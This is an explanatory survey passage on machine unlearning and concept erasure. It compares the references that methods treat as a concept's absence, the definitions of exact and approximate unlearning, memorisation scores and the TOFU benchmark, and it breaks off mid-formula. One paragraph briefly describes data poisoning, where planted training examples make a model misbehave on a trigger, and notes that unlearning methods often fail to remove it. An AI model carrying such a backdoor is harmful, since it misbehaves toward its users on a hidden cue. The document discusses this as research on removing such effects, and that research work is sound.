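# What counts as the absence of a concept in machine unlearning and concept erasure

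## Why erasing a concept requires a reference for its absence

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of certain data, a body of knowledge, or a behaviour from a machine-learning model that has already been trained. Concept erasure, a neighbouring field, aims to remove a single idea, such as a painter's style or nudity, from what a model represents or generates. Unlearning began with privacy law. Under European rules, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, and a company that has already trained a model on that data then has to deal with the model too. Developers now also want to remove copyrighted text, toxic content and dangerous knowledge, according to *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Ken Liu, 2024).

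Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers on a set of examples. Any one example can shift every weight a little, so its influence can't be cut out of a single place in the finished model. The obvious remedy is to train a new model from scratch by the same procedure, without the examples whose influence has to go. Those examples form the *forget set*, all the others form the *retain set*, and the new model is the *retrained model*. Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, and the filtering is rarely complete. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion 2.0, a text-to-image model trained on data from which its makers had filtered explicit pictures. The training took 150,000 hours of processor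 time, but on 4,703 test prompts the model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

Most methods therefore train the finished model a little further, which requires a target. "Do not produce X" doesn't supply one, because it permits every output except X. A language model that may no longer describe Joe Biden as a politician must still write something when a user asks who Biden is. Liu asks what it should write, and whether a classifier should answer at random for the images it has unlearned or be confidently wrong, and concludes that the choice can be up to the practitioner. The chosen target is the *reference*, meaning the output, representation or model that a method treats as the state in which the concept is absent.

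### The reference inside the training objective

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give a commonly used objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\,\ell(y_f\mid x;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\,\ell(y\mid x;\theta)$$

θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct answer and ℓ for the loss. D_f and D_r are the forget and retain sets, and the two E's are averages over them. The second term keeps the model good at everything else, and λ sets how much that term counts. The reference is y_f, in the first term. Liu and colleagues define it as the desired response after unlearning, and training pulls the model towards whatever response is chosen. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still sets out the problem as a forget term plus a weighted retain term, and describes the leading methods as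 variations on the forget loss and on λ.

Researchers have used very different things as y_f. For image classifiers, a common choice is a random label, which forces the model to fit noise, according to *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026). For language models, *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes one method that pairs each question in the forget set with one of 100 stock refusals, such as "I don't know". A method published alongside WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, targets the activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, rather than the output text. For hazardous inputs, it pushes the activations towards random vectors.

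Text-to-image models need more explanation, because the network inside them does not output a picture directly. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. At each stage the network receives the half-cleaned image together with the prompt and predicts the noise that remains. Write ε(c) for its prediction given a prompt c. During training the developers replace some prompts with an empty string, so the network also acquires an *unconditional* prediction, ε(∅), for the case with no prompt at all. Erasure methods then differ in what they train the network to predict when the prompt names the unwanted concept c:

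- Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use ε(∅), as if the user had typed nothing.
- *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) uses ε(a), where a is an *anchor*, a similar or broader concept. "Grumpy Cat", the name of one famous cat, becomes "cat".
- Gandikota and colleagues use ε(∅) − η[ε(c) − ε(∅)]. This goes past the empty prompt, in the direction away from the concept, by an amount that η sets. With η at zero it reduces to the empty prompt.

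Kim and colleagues object to anchors because it is unclear what should replace "violence" or "nudity". Neither approach has fallen out of use. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses both the anchor method and the one that overshoots the empty prompt as comparisons. The comparison methods in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) include a version of the overshooting loss adapted to newer image models, which predict a velocity instead of noise.

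| Family of methods | Typical model | What stands for the concept's absence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | any | the output of a model trained on the retain set only |
| Random labels | image classifier | a class drawn at random |
| Random activations | language model | a random internal vector |
| Empty prompt | text-to-image | the noise prediction without a prompt |
| "I don't know" | language model | a stock refusal |
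| Anchor | text-to-image | the noise prediction for a nearby concept |
| Gradient ascent | any | nothing specified |

Gradient ascent, in the last row, changes the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Yuan and colleagues call such methods *untargeted* because how the model will respond afterwards is unknown. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the general objective without y_f, as minus the forget loss plus the weighted retain loss. The forget loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the old answer. It is about 0.1 at p = 0.9, 4.6 at p = 0.01, and 9.2 at p = 0.0001. It has no maximum, so the objective does not specify the point at which the concept is gone.

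This causes practical problems. Liu and colleagues note that gradient ascent is sensitive to its settings and can make the whole model collapse. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* first tried the same approach, maximising the loss on pictures of the target, but abandoned it because it worsened results for closely related concepts. In language models, lowering the probability of a forbidden sentence can raise the probability of a paraphrase. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from Li and colleagues (2025) in which models stopped producing the target sequence but still produced the same knowledge in other words.

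A retrained model, by contrast, makes only a limited error on the data it never saw. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls the expected size of that error the deletion floor, and nothing in plain gradient ascent stops the error from rising past it. *H2DF* (2026) uses loss values from comparable texts outside the training data to set a target region for each forgotten example. The method pushes the loss up when it is below the region and hardly pushes it once inside, while an optional upper limit pulls the loss back down if it rises too far. In effect, this gives gradient ascent a reference, which is that the model should predict the forgotten text about as badly as text it never saw. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to memorise the forget set more thoroughly,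 then extrapolate from that model through the original and beyond it. This makes the optimisation steadier, but the procedure still gives a direction without specifying where to stop.

### A wolf, a dog and a truck

Suppose a classifier labels images as wolf, dog or truck. For each image, it computes a score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Given a photograph of a wolf, it assigns 0.90 to wolf, 0.08 to dog and 0.02 to truck (all numbers in this example are illustrative). Someone then asks to remove the wolf class. Unless the classifier gives no answer, the probabilities for dog and truck must still add up to one, so the 0.90 must be reassigned to one or both of them.

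| Candidate for "no wolf" | Dog | Truck | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | without the concept, the photo is uninformative |
| Old probabilities rescaled | 0.80 | 0.20 | the classifier's other opinions stand |
| Retrained model | 0.97 | 0.03 | this is what a classifier without wolves in its training would output |
| Refusal | – | – | the classifier has no business answering |

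Each rescaled figure is a remaining probability divided by the total that remains, so dog gets 0.08 / (1 − 0.90) = 0.80. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) give this formula in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* but argue that it is inadequate, because models retrained without a class assign more probability to similar classes than rescaling predicts. Their classifier retrained without automobiles labels most automobiles as trucks. The invented 0.97 follows that pattern.

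In *Machine Unlearning*, Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020) describe a method for deleting a class that requires choosing a vector of average scores that inputs from that class should receive on the remaining classes. They consider several choices. One is to cut off the deleted class's output and keep the other scores, which gives the rescaled probabilities of the example. Another is to set the vector to zero, which gives the even split for the average wolf photo. They also try random values. They prefer to shift the old scores to a normal level while keeping their pattern, because they think a deleted class should be misclassified in a "natural" way. This preference already assumes a view of what absence looks like, and they check it against models retrained without the class.

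Gradient ascent would lower the 0.90, but the split between dog and truck would depend on whatever the weights happened to be. The split matters because a program that acts on the most probable class would treat the wolf as a dog under the second and third candidates, and would have to choose between dog and truck at random under the first.

Forget accuracy, the usual test of success, does not distinguish between the four candidates. It is the share of forget-class images that still get their old label, and it is zero for all four. When Gao and colleagues removed one class from a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the retrained model scored 0.00 per cent, and so did models treated with random labels, a form of gradient ascent and several other methods. Accuracy on the retained classes was also close, at 94.7 per cent for the retrained model and 92.9 per cent for random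 labels. Judged only by these two measures, the methods appear to give almost the same result.

### Data, concepts and dispositions

People disagree about references partly because they are removing different kinds of thing. Suppose a photographer withdraws forty wolf pictures from a training set that contains thousands. A classifier retrained without them would still recognise wolves, so the unlearned classifier should still give a wolf photo a score of roughly 0.90 for wolf. Triantafillou and colleagues call this *untraining*, which means removing only the influence of the particular examples in the forget set. In their example with shapes, a model untrained on two circles and a star still classifies the circles correctly, because other circles remain in the data, but gets the star wrong, because few other stars remain.

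Removing the concept of a wolf is a larger task than removing specific wolf pictures, because every wolf picture must count as deleted, including those nobody has listed. Gandikota and colleagues made this distinction in 2023, observing that a model may have learned nudity or an artist's style from a large and unknown part of its training data. Similarly, one well-known project tried to stop a language model from generating Harry Potter content, whether the model had learned it from the novels, blog posts or news articles. Triantafillou and colleagues propose a second retrained model as the reference for removing a concept, one that never trained on any instance of it. They concede that some abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, may come from so many different examples that there is no natural subset to leave out.

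The third possible target is a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way. The operator of a wildlife camera might want the system to stop reporting wolves to the public, so that poachers cannot find them, but not mind if the classifier still distinguishes wolves from dogs internally. This is *suppression*, in which the model retains the information but stops revealing it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that goals of this sort are defined by a policy and cannot be defined by training data. For example, someone who wants a language model to "forget" bomb-making has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or broadly relevant chemistry as well.

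A method can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on another model's worked mathematical solutions. If it later refuses the questions in that dataset, it passes a test of its disposition, but the data's influence remains if it still solves other hard problems better than it would have without the data. The tasks are easy to confuse because researchers use "unlearning" for different ones. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified set of examples, while Triantafillou and colleagues call that task "untraining" and use "unlearning" for the removal of the whole concept.

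### The positions and what divides them

The best-established position is that the reference should be the retrained model, because that is what would have existed without the data. A rival view is that it should be an output that carries no information, such as a random vector, an even split or the output for an empty prompt. Some researchers would have the model refuse or admit ignorance, which at least avoids confident falsehoods. Others would substitute a nearby concept so that the user still gets a usable picture or sentence. A stricter group focuses less on the model's outputs and more on whether anyone with access to the model could recover the information. Still others deny that one reference fits all cases and choose it according to the purpose of the removal.

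These positions disagree on several questions. One is whether "the model without the concept" refers to a single model, since a dataset without wolves might keep or lose the husky pictures, the captions that mention wolves, and the fairy tales. Another is whether the substitute gives the concept away, as a refusal does if only wolf photos trigger it. Researchers who explain the decisions of neural networks met a related difficulty earlier, when they had to choose an input to represent a missing feature and found that even a blank image is a particular input with its own content. Some of the dispute can be tested by training models that never saw the concept and measuring how they respond to it.

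## The retrained model as the reference

Suppose a company has trained a classifier on photographs it had no right to use. A natural remedy is to replace it with a retrained model, the classifier that would have existed without those photographs. Random labels, refusals and nearby concepts each rely on someone's assumption about how a model that never learned the concept should behave. Retraining doesn't require that assumption, because researchers can train the model and measure what it does.

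Using the retrained model as the reference also means that a method can forget too much as well as too little. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) tested methods for forgetting a random tenth of the training images of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The original classifier labelled all of these images correctly. Classifiers retrained without them still got 94.3 per cent right, about the same as on new test images (93.8 per cent), because they had learned what the classes look like from the remaining photographs. A method that reduced this accuracy to zero would forget too much. It would also make the deleted photographs stand out, since the classifier would fail on them and succeed on similar ones.

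*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of overshoot in language models. It scores forgetting from 0 to 1, where a higher score means less remaining knowledge. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set scored 0.97, while the reference model, which had never seen the forget set, scored 0.31. The gradient ascent method scored 0.003 out of 1 on privacy, a score that falls as a model's behaviour departs from the reference model's.

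### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the full training data, made up of D_f and D_r. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model and A(D_r) the retrained one. U is an unlearning procedure that starts from the original model. Exact unlearning requires, for every D and every D_f,

$$\mathcal{L}\big(U(A(D),D_f,D)\big)=\mathcal{L}\big(A(D_r)\big)$$

where 𝓛 stands for the probability distribution over the models that a procedure can produce.

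The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order, so two retraining runs on the same data end with different weights and may give different outputs for individual images. If the definition compared individual sets of weights, even a second retraining run would fail the test against the first. An unlearning procedure can, however, reproduce the range of models that retraining yields and how often it yields each kind.

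Few methods for large models can meet the exact standard. The usual relaxation, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from Neel and colleagues (2021), borrows from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect a published result. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set M of possible models,

$$\Pr[A(D_r)\in M]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),D_f,D)\in M]+\delta$$

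$$\Pr[U(A(D),D_f,D)\in M]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_r)\in M]+\delta$$

M can be any property an inspector might check, such as "labels this deleted photograph a dog". Suppose 20 per cent of retrained models have that property, and take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the share among unlearned models may be at most 1.105 × 0.20 + 0.01, or 23.1 per cent. The first inequality gives a minimum of (0.20 − 0.01) / 1.105, or 17.2 per cent. If ε and δ are both zero, the two shares must be equal for every property, which is exact unlearning.

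Yoon and colleagues allow other measures of distance, including ones that compare the models' answers to a set of prompts instead of their weights. They require only that the comparison be with a model retrained on D_r.

### Consequences and objections

Yoon and colleagues, who want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this kind of deletion, accept two consequences that a developer may dislike.

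Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capabilities" for skills or tendencies that a model owes to the forget set and that extend beyond the examples in it. If a retrained model would lack such a skill, the unlearned model must lose it too, however useful it is. A method designed to preserve the skill may be a good way to edit or restrict a model, but in their terms it isn't unlearning. Likewise, a skill that the retrained model has should survive. Data poisoning is a clear case of a tendency that unlearning should remove. An attacker adds training examples that make the model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appears, and a model retrained without those examples wouldn't react to the trigger. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such effects, even though the forget set consisted entirely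 of the poisoned examples.

The other consequence is hallucination. A language model that has never read about a minor novelist may still name a birthplace when a user asks for one. Yoon and colleagues regard such errors as an expected result of removing information. They judge an unlearned model by whether it behaves as the retrained model would under the same conditions. If the retrained model invents a city, an unlearned model that replies "I don't know" fails this test.

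They answer five objections. The most practical is that nobody can retrain a frontier model just to obtain a reference. They reply that a goal can be well defined even when it is hard to reach, and that researchers without a retrained model should name the best available substitute or make a weaker claim. That seems right as a point about definitions, but it also means claims about the largest models will usually depend on how good the substitute is.

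A second objection is that users only need protection from seeing the content, so it is enough to reliably keep it out of the model's outputs. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often sufficient. They add that paraphrased or translated questions, a little further training, or storing the weights at lower precision can bring back content that a model seemed to have forgotten.

The most direct objection to using a retrained model as the reference is that it may not be what anybody wants. It can hallucinate, and it can still reveal the deleted information if the same facts appear elsewhere in the training data. Yoon and colleagues reply that unlearning does not guarantee that a model will be truthful or withhold the deleted information. They argue that if the facts remain in data the developer may use, both the retrained and the unlearned model should be able to state them, and that a requirement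 to withhold them anyway is a policy. They decline to say which goal is preferable. Their reply defends their definition of unlearning better than it defends the reference, because a person whose home address appears in two documents still has a problem if the developer deletes only one.

The remaining two objections are about terminology. Some researchers think "unlearning" is a natural name for removing dangerous or unwanted knowledge. Yoon and colleagues reply that a policy, not the training data, defines such goals. Others would keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided each label has its own reference and standard of evidence.

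### Untraining and unlearning

For Triantafillou and colleagues, untraining and unlearning differ only in which data the retraining leaves out. Let S be the forget set, and let S^full be the complete set of training examples that show a concept or behaviour. The two targets are then

$$\text{untraining: } A(D\setminus S)\qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: } A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}}),\quad S\subseteq S^{\text{full}}$$

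Untraining aims to remove only the examples in S, while unlearning treats S as a sample from which the method has to generalise to everything of the same kind. The two have the same target if S contains every example of the concept.

How far apart they are otherwise depends on how much a model relies on particular examples. Vitaly Feldman proposed a way to define this in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). The memorisation score of example i, with input x_i and label y_i, is

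$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus\{i\})}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

The first term is the share of models that label the example correctly when it is in the training data, and the second is the share that do so when it is not. As in the definitions above, the probabilities are taken over many training runs with different random seeds.

Take one photograph of a wolf from a collection that contains thousands (the figures are illustrative):

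| Training data | Chance of labelling the photograph correctly |
|---|---|
| everything | 95% |
| everything except this photograph | 90% |
| everything except wolves | 10% |

The memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, so untraining the photograph should lower the classifier's chance of classifying it correctly by five percentage points. A procedure that left the model unchanged would already be close to that target. Unlearning wolves should lower the chance by 85 points. A method that lowered it from 95 to 10 per cent would therefore succeed at unlearning wolves but fail badly at untraining the photograph.

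A mislabelled example, by contrast, can have a high memorisation score. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A model can learn that label if the picture is in its training data, but would almost never guess it otherwise, so the score is close to 1. Untraining this picture completely changes the model's answer to it, but may hardly change its answers to other pictures. Triantafillou and colleagues measure effects on other examples with a related quantity, cross-influence, which is the change in accuracy on example j when example i leaves the training data. Untraining examples with low scores on both measures changes nothing. If memorisation is high and cross-influence is low, the model loses accuracy on the deleted examples and little else. If both are high, it also loses accuracy on other examples.

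Memorisation scores for individual examples may not predict the effect of withdrawing several similar ones at once. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that two near-identical pictures, unlike anything else in the data, both get low scores even if the model has memorised them, because training on either one is enough for the model to learn the other. Deleting both could still have a large effect. The scores also take a lot of computation, since calculating them directly means retraining many times for each example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, therefore estimate a closely related quantity from models trained on subsamples of the data.

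The difference between the two tasks affects which methods work and which tests make sense. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues (2024) on removing corrupted training data. Methods that worked when the researchers had found all the corrupted examples failed badly when they had found only some. For testing, a membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given example was in its training data. If the attack fails on the forget set, that is evidence of successful untraining, but the model may still have all its knowledge of the concept from other examples.

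Unlearning in this sense requires S^full to exist, and finding it can be hard. Forty photographs of wolves in snow could be a sample of wolves, wild animals or winter scenes. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a partial forget set doesn't determine the concept. For abilities such as edge detection, there may be no S^full at all. Even where S^full exists, "without the concept" may not describe a single counterfactual.

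### Removing a distribution

Distributional unlearning tries to avoid the need for a complete list. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, start from two probability distributions, p₁ for the unwanted kind of data and p₂ for the kind to keep. They look for an edited dataset with a distribution p that satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p)\ge\alpha\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p)\le\varepsilon$$

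KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse description of data from the first. The distribution of the edited data must therefore be a poor description of the unwanted data and a good description of the wanted data. (The tolerance ε here is separate from the ε in (ε, δ)-unlearning.) The developer then trains on the edited data.

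For bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, Allouah and colleagues work out the smallest ε for any α. With K = KL(p₁‖p₂), it is

$$\varepsilon=\big(\sqrt{\alpha}-\sqrt{K}\big)^2\qquad\text{for }\alpha\ge K$$

If K is 4, then α = 4 can be met with ε = 0, because p can equal p₂. This choice of p keeps no trace of the unwanted distribution and corresponds to retraining without S^full. Setting α = 9 gives ε = (3 − 2)² = 1, so p has to move away from the distribution of the wanted data. The definition sets a minimum distance from the unwanted data but no maximum, so a developer who sets α above K requires more distance than the absence of that data would produce.

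Their experiments also show how much of a category can be deleted before a model stops recognising it. They deleted cat pictures from CIFAR-10 and retrained. When they chose the pictures at random, they had to delete 80 per cent of them to halve the accuracy on cats. When they started with the pictures that differed most from the rest of the data, 50 per cent was enough. In a collection of online comments, when they deleted at random, they had to delete every toxic comment to halve the share of toxic comments that a classifier caught. When they deleted selectively, they had to delete 85 per cent. These results support Triantafillou and colleagues' distinction, because a model may still recognise a category well even when the forget set covers most of it.

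The conference version, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, concludes that a domain's influence often comes from a small subset of its examples. *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (2026) replaces the divergences with a definition based on hypothesis tests and extends the mathematical results to high-dimensional data. Both approaches change the data, and someone still has to train a model on what is left.

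### Substitutes for a retrained model

Yoon and colleagues name three substitutes to use when retraining requires too many resources, and ask researchers to state what the one they choose does and doesn't approximate.

- An earlier checkpoint is a copy of the model saved before it first met the forget set. It contains no trace of that data, but it also lacks everything the model learned afterwards from the retain set. If the unwanted examples were spread through the whole training run, no suitable checkpoint exists.
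- A small-scale retrain uses a smaller model or less data, with and without the forget set. It can show the direction of an effect, but larger models may generalise differently from the same examples.
- A matched-stage retrain repeats only the stage of training that used the forget set. If a developer added the data during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a general model to a task, it is enough to go back to the general model and repeat the fine-tuning without them. This works only if the earlier stage didn't contain the same information.

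A fourth substitute uses data the model was not trained on. Mirlach and colleagues reason that the model should respond to a deleted example as it would to any other unfamiliar example of its class. Their method, ReGUn, holds out a set of images before training. For each batch of forget images, it draws a held-out batch with the same number of images from each class, runs the original model on that batch and averages the predicted probabilities into a single distribution q. It then trains the model to move its prediction for every forget image towards q, while also training it on the correct labels of retain images.

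Mirlach and colleagues scored each method by its average gap from the retrained model on four measures: accuracy on retain, forget and test images, and the success of a membership inference attack. They tried forget sets of 1, 10 and 50 per cent. ReGUn came closest to retraining in four of the six main comparisons and second closest in the other two. With a larger network and half of the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet as the forget set, ReGUn's average gap was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the next best method.

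ReGUn did worse in some settings than its averages suggest. With 10 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet to forget, its test accuracy was 52.7 per cent, compared with 59.3 per cent for the retrained model. With 1 per cent to forget, it forgot too much, labelling 52.9 per cent of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 61.5 per cent for the retrained model.

This may be partly because ReGUn gives all images in a batch the same target, q. If a batch contains roughly equal numbers from ten classes, and the model recognises most held-out images, the average prediction gives each class a probability of about one tenth. A retrained model shown a cat would usually put most of its probability on "cat". ReGUn therefore matches the average prediction for unseen images, which can be much less certain than the prediction for any one of them.

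This averaging also helps explain a result that surprised Mirlach and colleagues. They replaced the original model, which had seen the forget set, with a retrained model as the source of q, and in most settings the outcome hardly changed. For 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, the average gap was 1.99 points with the original model and 2.02 with the retrained one. The two models disagreed about individual images, especially forgotten ones, but averaging removed between 88 and 97 per cent of their disagreement on held-out images. When the task was to forget a whole class, differences between the models remained after averaging, and the retrained model supplied a better target. This is expected, because an unseen photograph of a wolf is a fair substitute for a deleted one, but a model trained on wolves can't show how a model trained without them would respond to such a photograph.

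*Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching* tries to avoid this problem by estimating the retrained model's outputs. According to Mirlach and colleagues, it does so with data attribution, a set of techniques for predicting how a model's outputs would change if particular examples were removed from the training data. This gives the unlearned model a separate target for each example, though each target is only as accurate as the prediction.

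### Fictitious authors and the TOFU benchmark

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for which retraining takes little compute. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The reference is a matched-stage retrain, which they call the retain model. It is the same general model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Because the authors are fictional, the general model's training data can't have included them, which removes the main weakness of this substitute.

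To find out what a model still knows, the benchmark compares right answers with wrong ones. For a question q, let ã be a paraphrase of the correct answer and let 𝒜 be a set of five answers with the same form but false content. The truth ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{\hat a\in\mathcal{A}}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where |a| is the length of an answer in tokens, the words or word fragments that the model processes. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers don't lose out. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrased answer names historical fiction, and one of the false answers names romance. Suppose a model gives the true answer 0.6 per token and the false ones 0.3 on average. Its truth ratio is 0.5, which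 shows that it favours the truth. A model that has never heard of Montenegro might give 0.4 to both, for a ratio of 1. The paraphrase matters because a model can stop producing the exact sentence it trained on and still prefer the right answer in other words.

Maini and colleagues calculate this ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain model. They then compare the two collections of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value x, the test takes the share of ratios at or below x in each collection, and its statistic is the largest difference between the two shares:

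$$D_{\text{KS}}=\sup_x\,|F_{\text{unlearned}}(x)-F_{\text{retain}}(x)|$$

The *forget quality* is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both collections came from the same distribution. The test compares whole distributions rather than only averages or medians, since two models can have the same average ratio and quite different spreads. It compares ratios rather than answer probabilities because the probabilities can differ between two retain models that differ only in their random seeds.

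Before any unlearning, the comparison with the retain model gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the 20-author forget set. None of the four methods tested solved the task. With two authors to forget, no method reached the usual threshold of 0.05, even after twice the normal amount of training. With larger forget sets, some models scored well but had become unusable. After two rounds of unlearning, one model answered a question about an author's plans with a phrase ending in "running running running".

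This test is weaker than the definitions it stands in for. Exact and (ε, δ)-unlearning compare distributions over models, whereas forget quality compares the distributions of ratios over questions for one unlearned model and one retain model. The two models could have the same overall spread of ratios and still differ on many individual questions. A high p-value means only that the test detected no difference, and it is less likely to detect one with the 40 questions about two authors than with the 400 about twenty. Maini and colleagues considered a test closer to the definitions, from a 2023 competition whose guidelines called for more than 500 copies of each model, but judged that it would take too much computation for language models.

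Dorna and colleagues tested the truth ratio itself on 30 models that had learned the relevant facts and 30 that hadn't. It separated the two groups better than any of the eleven other measures they tried, with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It was much worse at predicting how quickly a model would regain the facts after further training on them. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality depends heavily on which wording of the answer researchers use. Researchers still use forget quality; *TULIP* (2026), for example, applies it to TOFU and to a second benchmark in which a model has to forget a sales contract between two companies.

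Many other evaluations use no retrained model, or use one for only some measures. Yoon and colleagues note that several later studies use TOFU's questions but drop the retrained model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as success. MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and books, compares models with a retrained one for privacy, but treats lower scores as better for memorised text and facts. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, and WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, use no retrained reference. A model that refuses every question would score well on forgetting under such measures, however much it differed from a retrained model.

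Even when researchers have a retrained model, requiring the unlearned model to match it may be too strict. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, argue that a model can fail this comparison even though it has forgotten the data, because the unlearning procedure introduces harmless differences. They cite a result by Yu and colleagues (2025) that gradient-based methods can't match retraining if they ignore the path the original training took, such as the order of the training data. They propose a relative test of whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. This test more fairly separates harmless differences from a failure to forget, but it is a much lower standard, since a model can be closer to the retrained one and still keep part of what it was supposed to lose.

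## Unconditional, random and maximally uncertain outputs

Even a developer who retrains the model may not like the result. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4o classed 74 per cent of a TOFU retain model's answers about authors absent from its training data as hallucinations. The model described one invented author's father, a civil engineer in the dataset, as a renowned makeup artist. Yuan and colleagues worry that people will believe such answers, and that a person who asked for deletion may then have to publish the truth to correct them.

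A neutral output, such as an even spread over all possible words, a random vector or the prediction for an empty prompt, contains no false biography. It also doesn't require a second model or a decision about what should replace "nudity". Some of these methods don't require examples either. Gandikota and colleagues' Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) needs only the concept's name, because it trains on the original model's predictions. *FADE* (2026) applies the same target to video, arguing that "concept-free" videos would be expensive to collect and impossible to define cleanly. The methods for classifiers and language models need examples of what to forget, but not always a complete list.

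### Random labels and untrained networks

The simplest version gives wrong labels to the images the model should forget. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) do this in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* to "muddy the model's understanding" of the data. To remove a class, they give every image in it a random wrong label and train the network a little further. To remove individual images, they replace each one in the training data with a few copies that have random wrong labels.

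Random labels are a slightly biased target. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026) gives the usual rule as a uniform draw from all classes except the correct one. With ten classes, a network that can't memorise each image's new label does best by giving each wrong class a probability of 1/9 and the correct class zero, whereas a classifier with no information would give every class 1/10. The random labels therefore train the network to avoid the correct class, which requires it to recognise that class.

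Random or maximally uncertain outputs do little harm as a target when a whole class must be forgotten, but they are a poor target for a random sample of images, most of which a retrained classifier would still label correctly. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that relabelling entire images makes a classifier forget too much. Its method adds correct information by mixing parts of retained images into the images to be forgotten. Without this information, the classifier still forgot too much.

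The "bad teacher" method takes a second approach, training the finished model to match the outputs of an untrained network with random weights on the forget set. *RULER* (2026) tested a version of this on tabular data, using the true labels to preserve performance on the retain set. The resulting models passed tests of their outputs whatever share of the data they had to forget. But when that share was 1 per cent, the method moved the model's internal representations of forgotten records further from those of retained records than any of four other methods did. For ordinary records that may be too far, since a network retrained without them would presumably process them much like similar records it had kept.

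The teacher doesn't have to be completely untrained. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) trains its teacher on a support set until it reaches a chosen accuracy. More accurate teachers match a retrained model's results on the forget set more closely, and a moderately accurate teacher was good enough for unlearning. Such a teacher is no longer a neutral reference, because it serves as a substitute for retraining that takes less computation.

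### Maximum entropy

Yuan and colleagues apply the idea of an untrained network to language models. Their reasons are that such a network can't leak anything about the forget set, and that its behaviour is easy to specify, because it guesses at random among all tokens. They therefore skip the network and use the even distribution directly. For each token in the forget set, including those in the questions, they minimise

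$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,U)=\log K-H(P_t)$$

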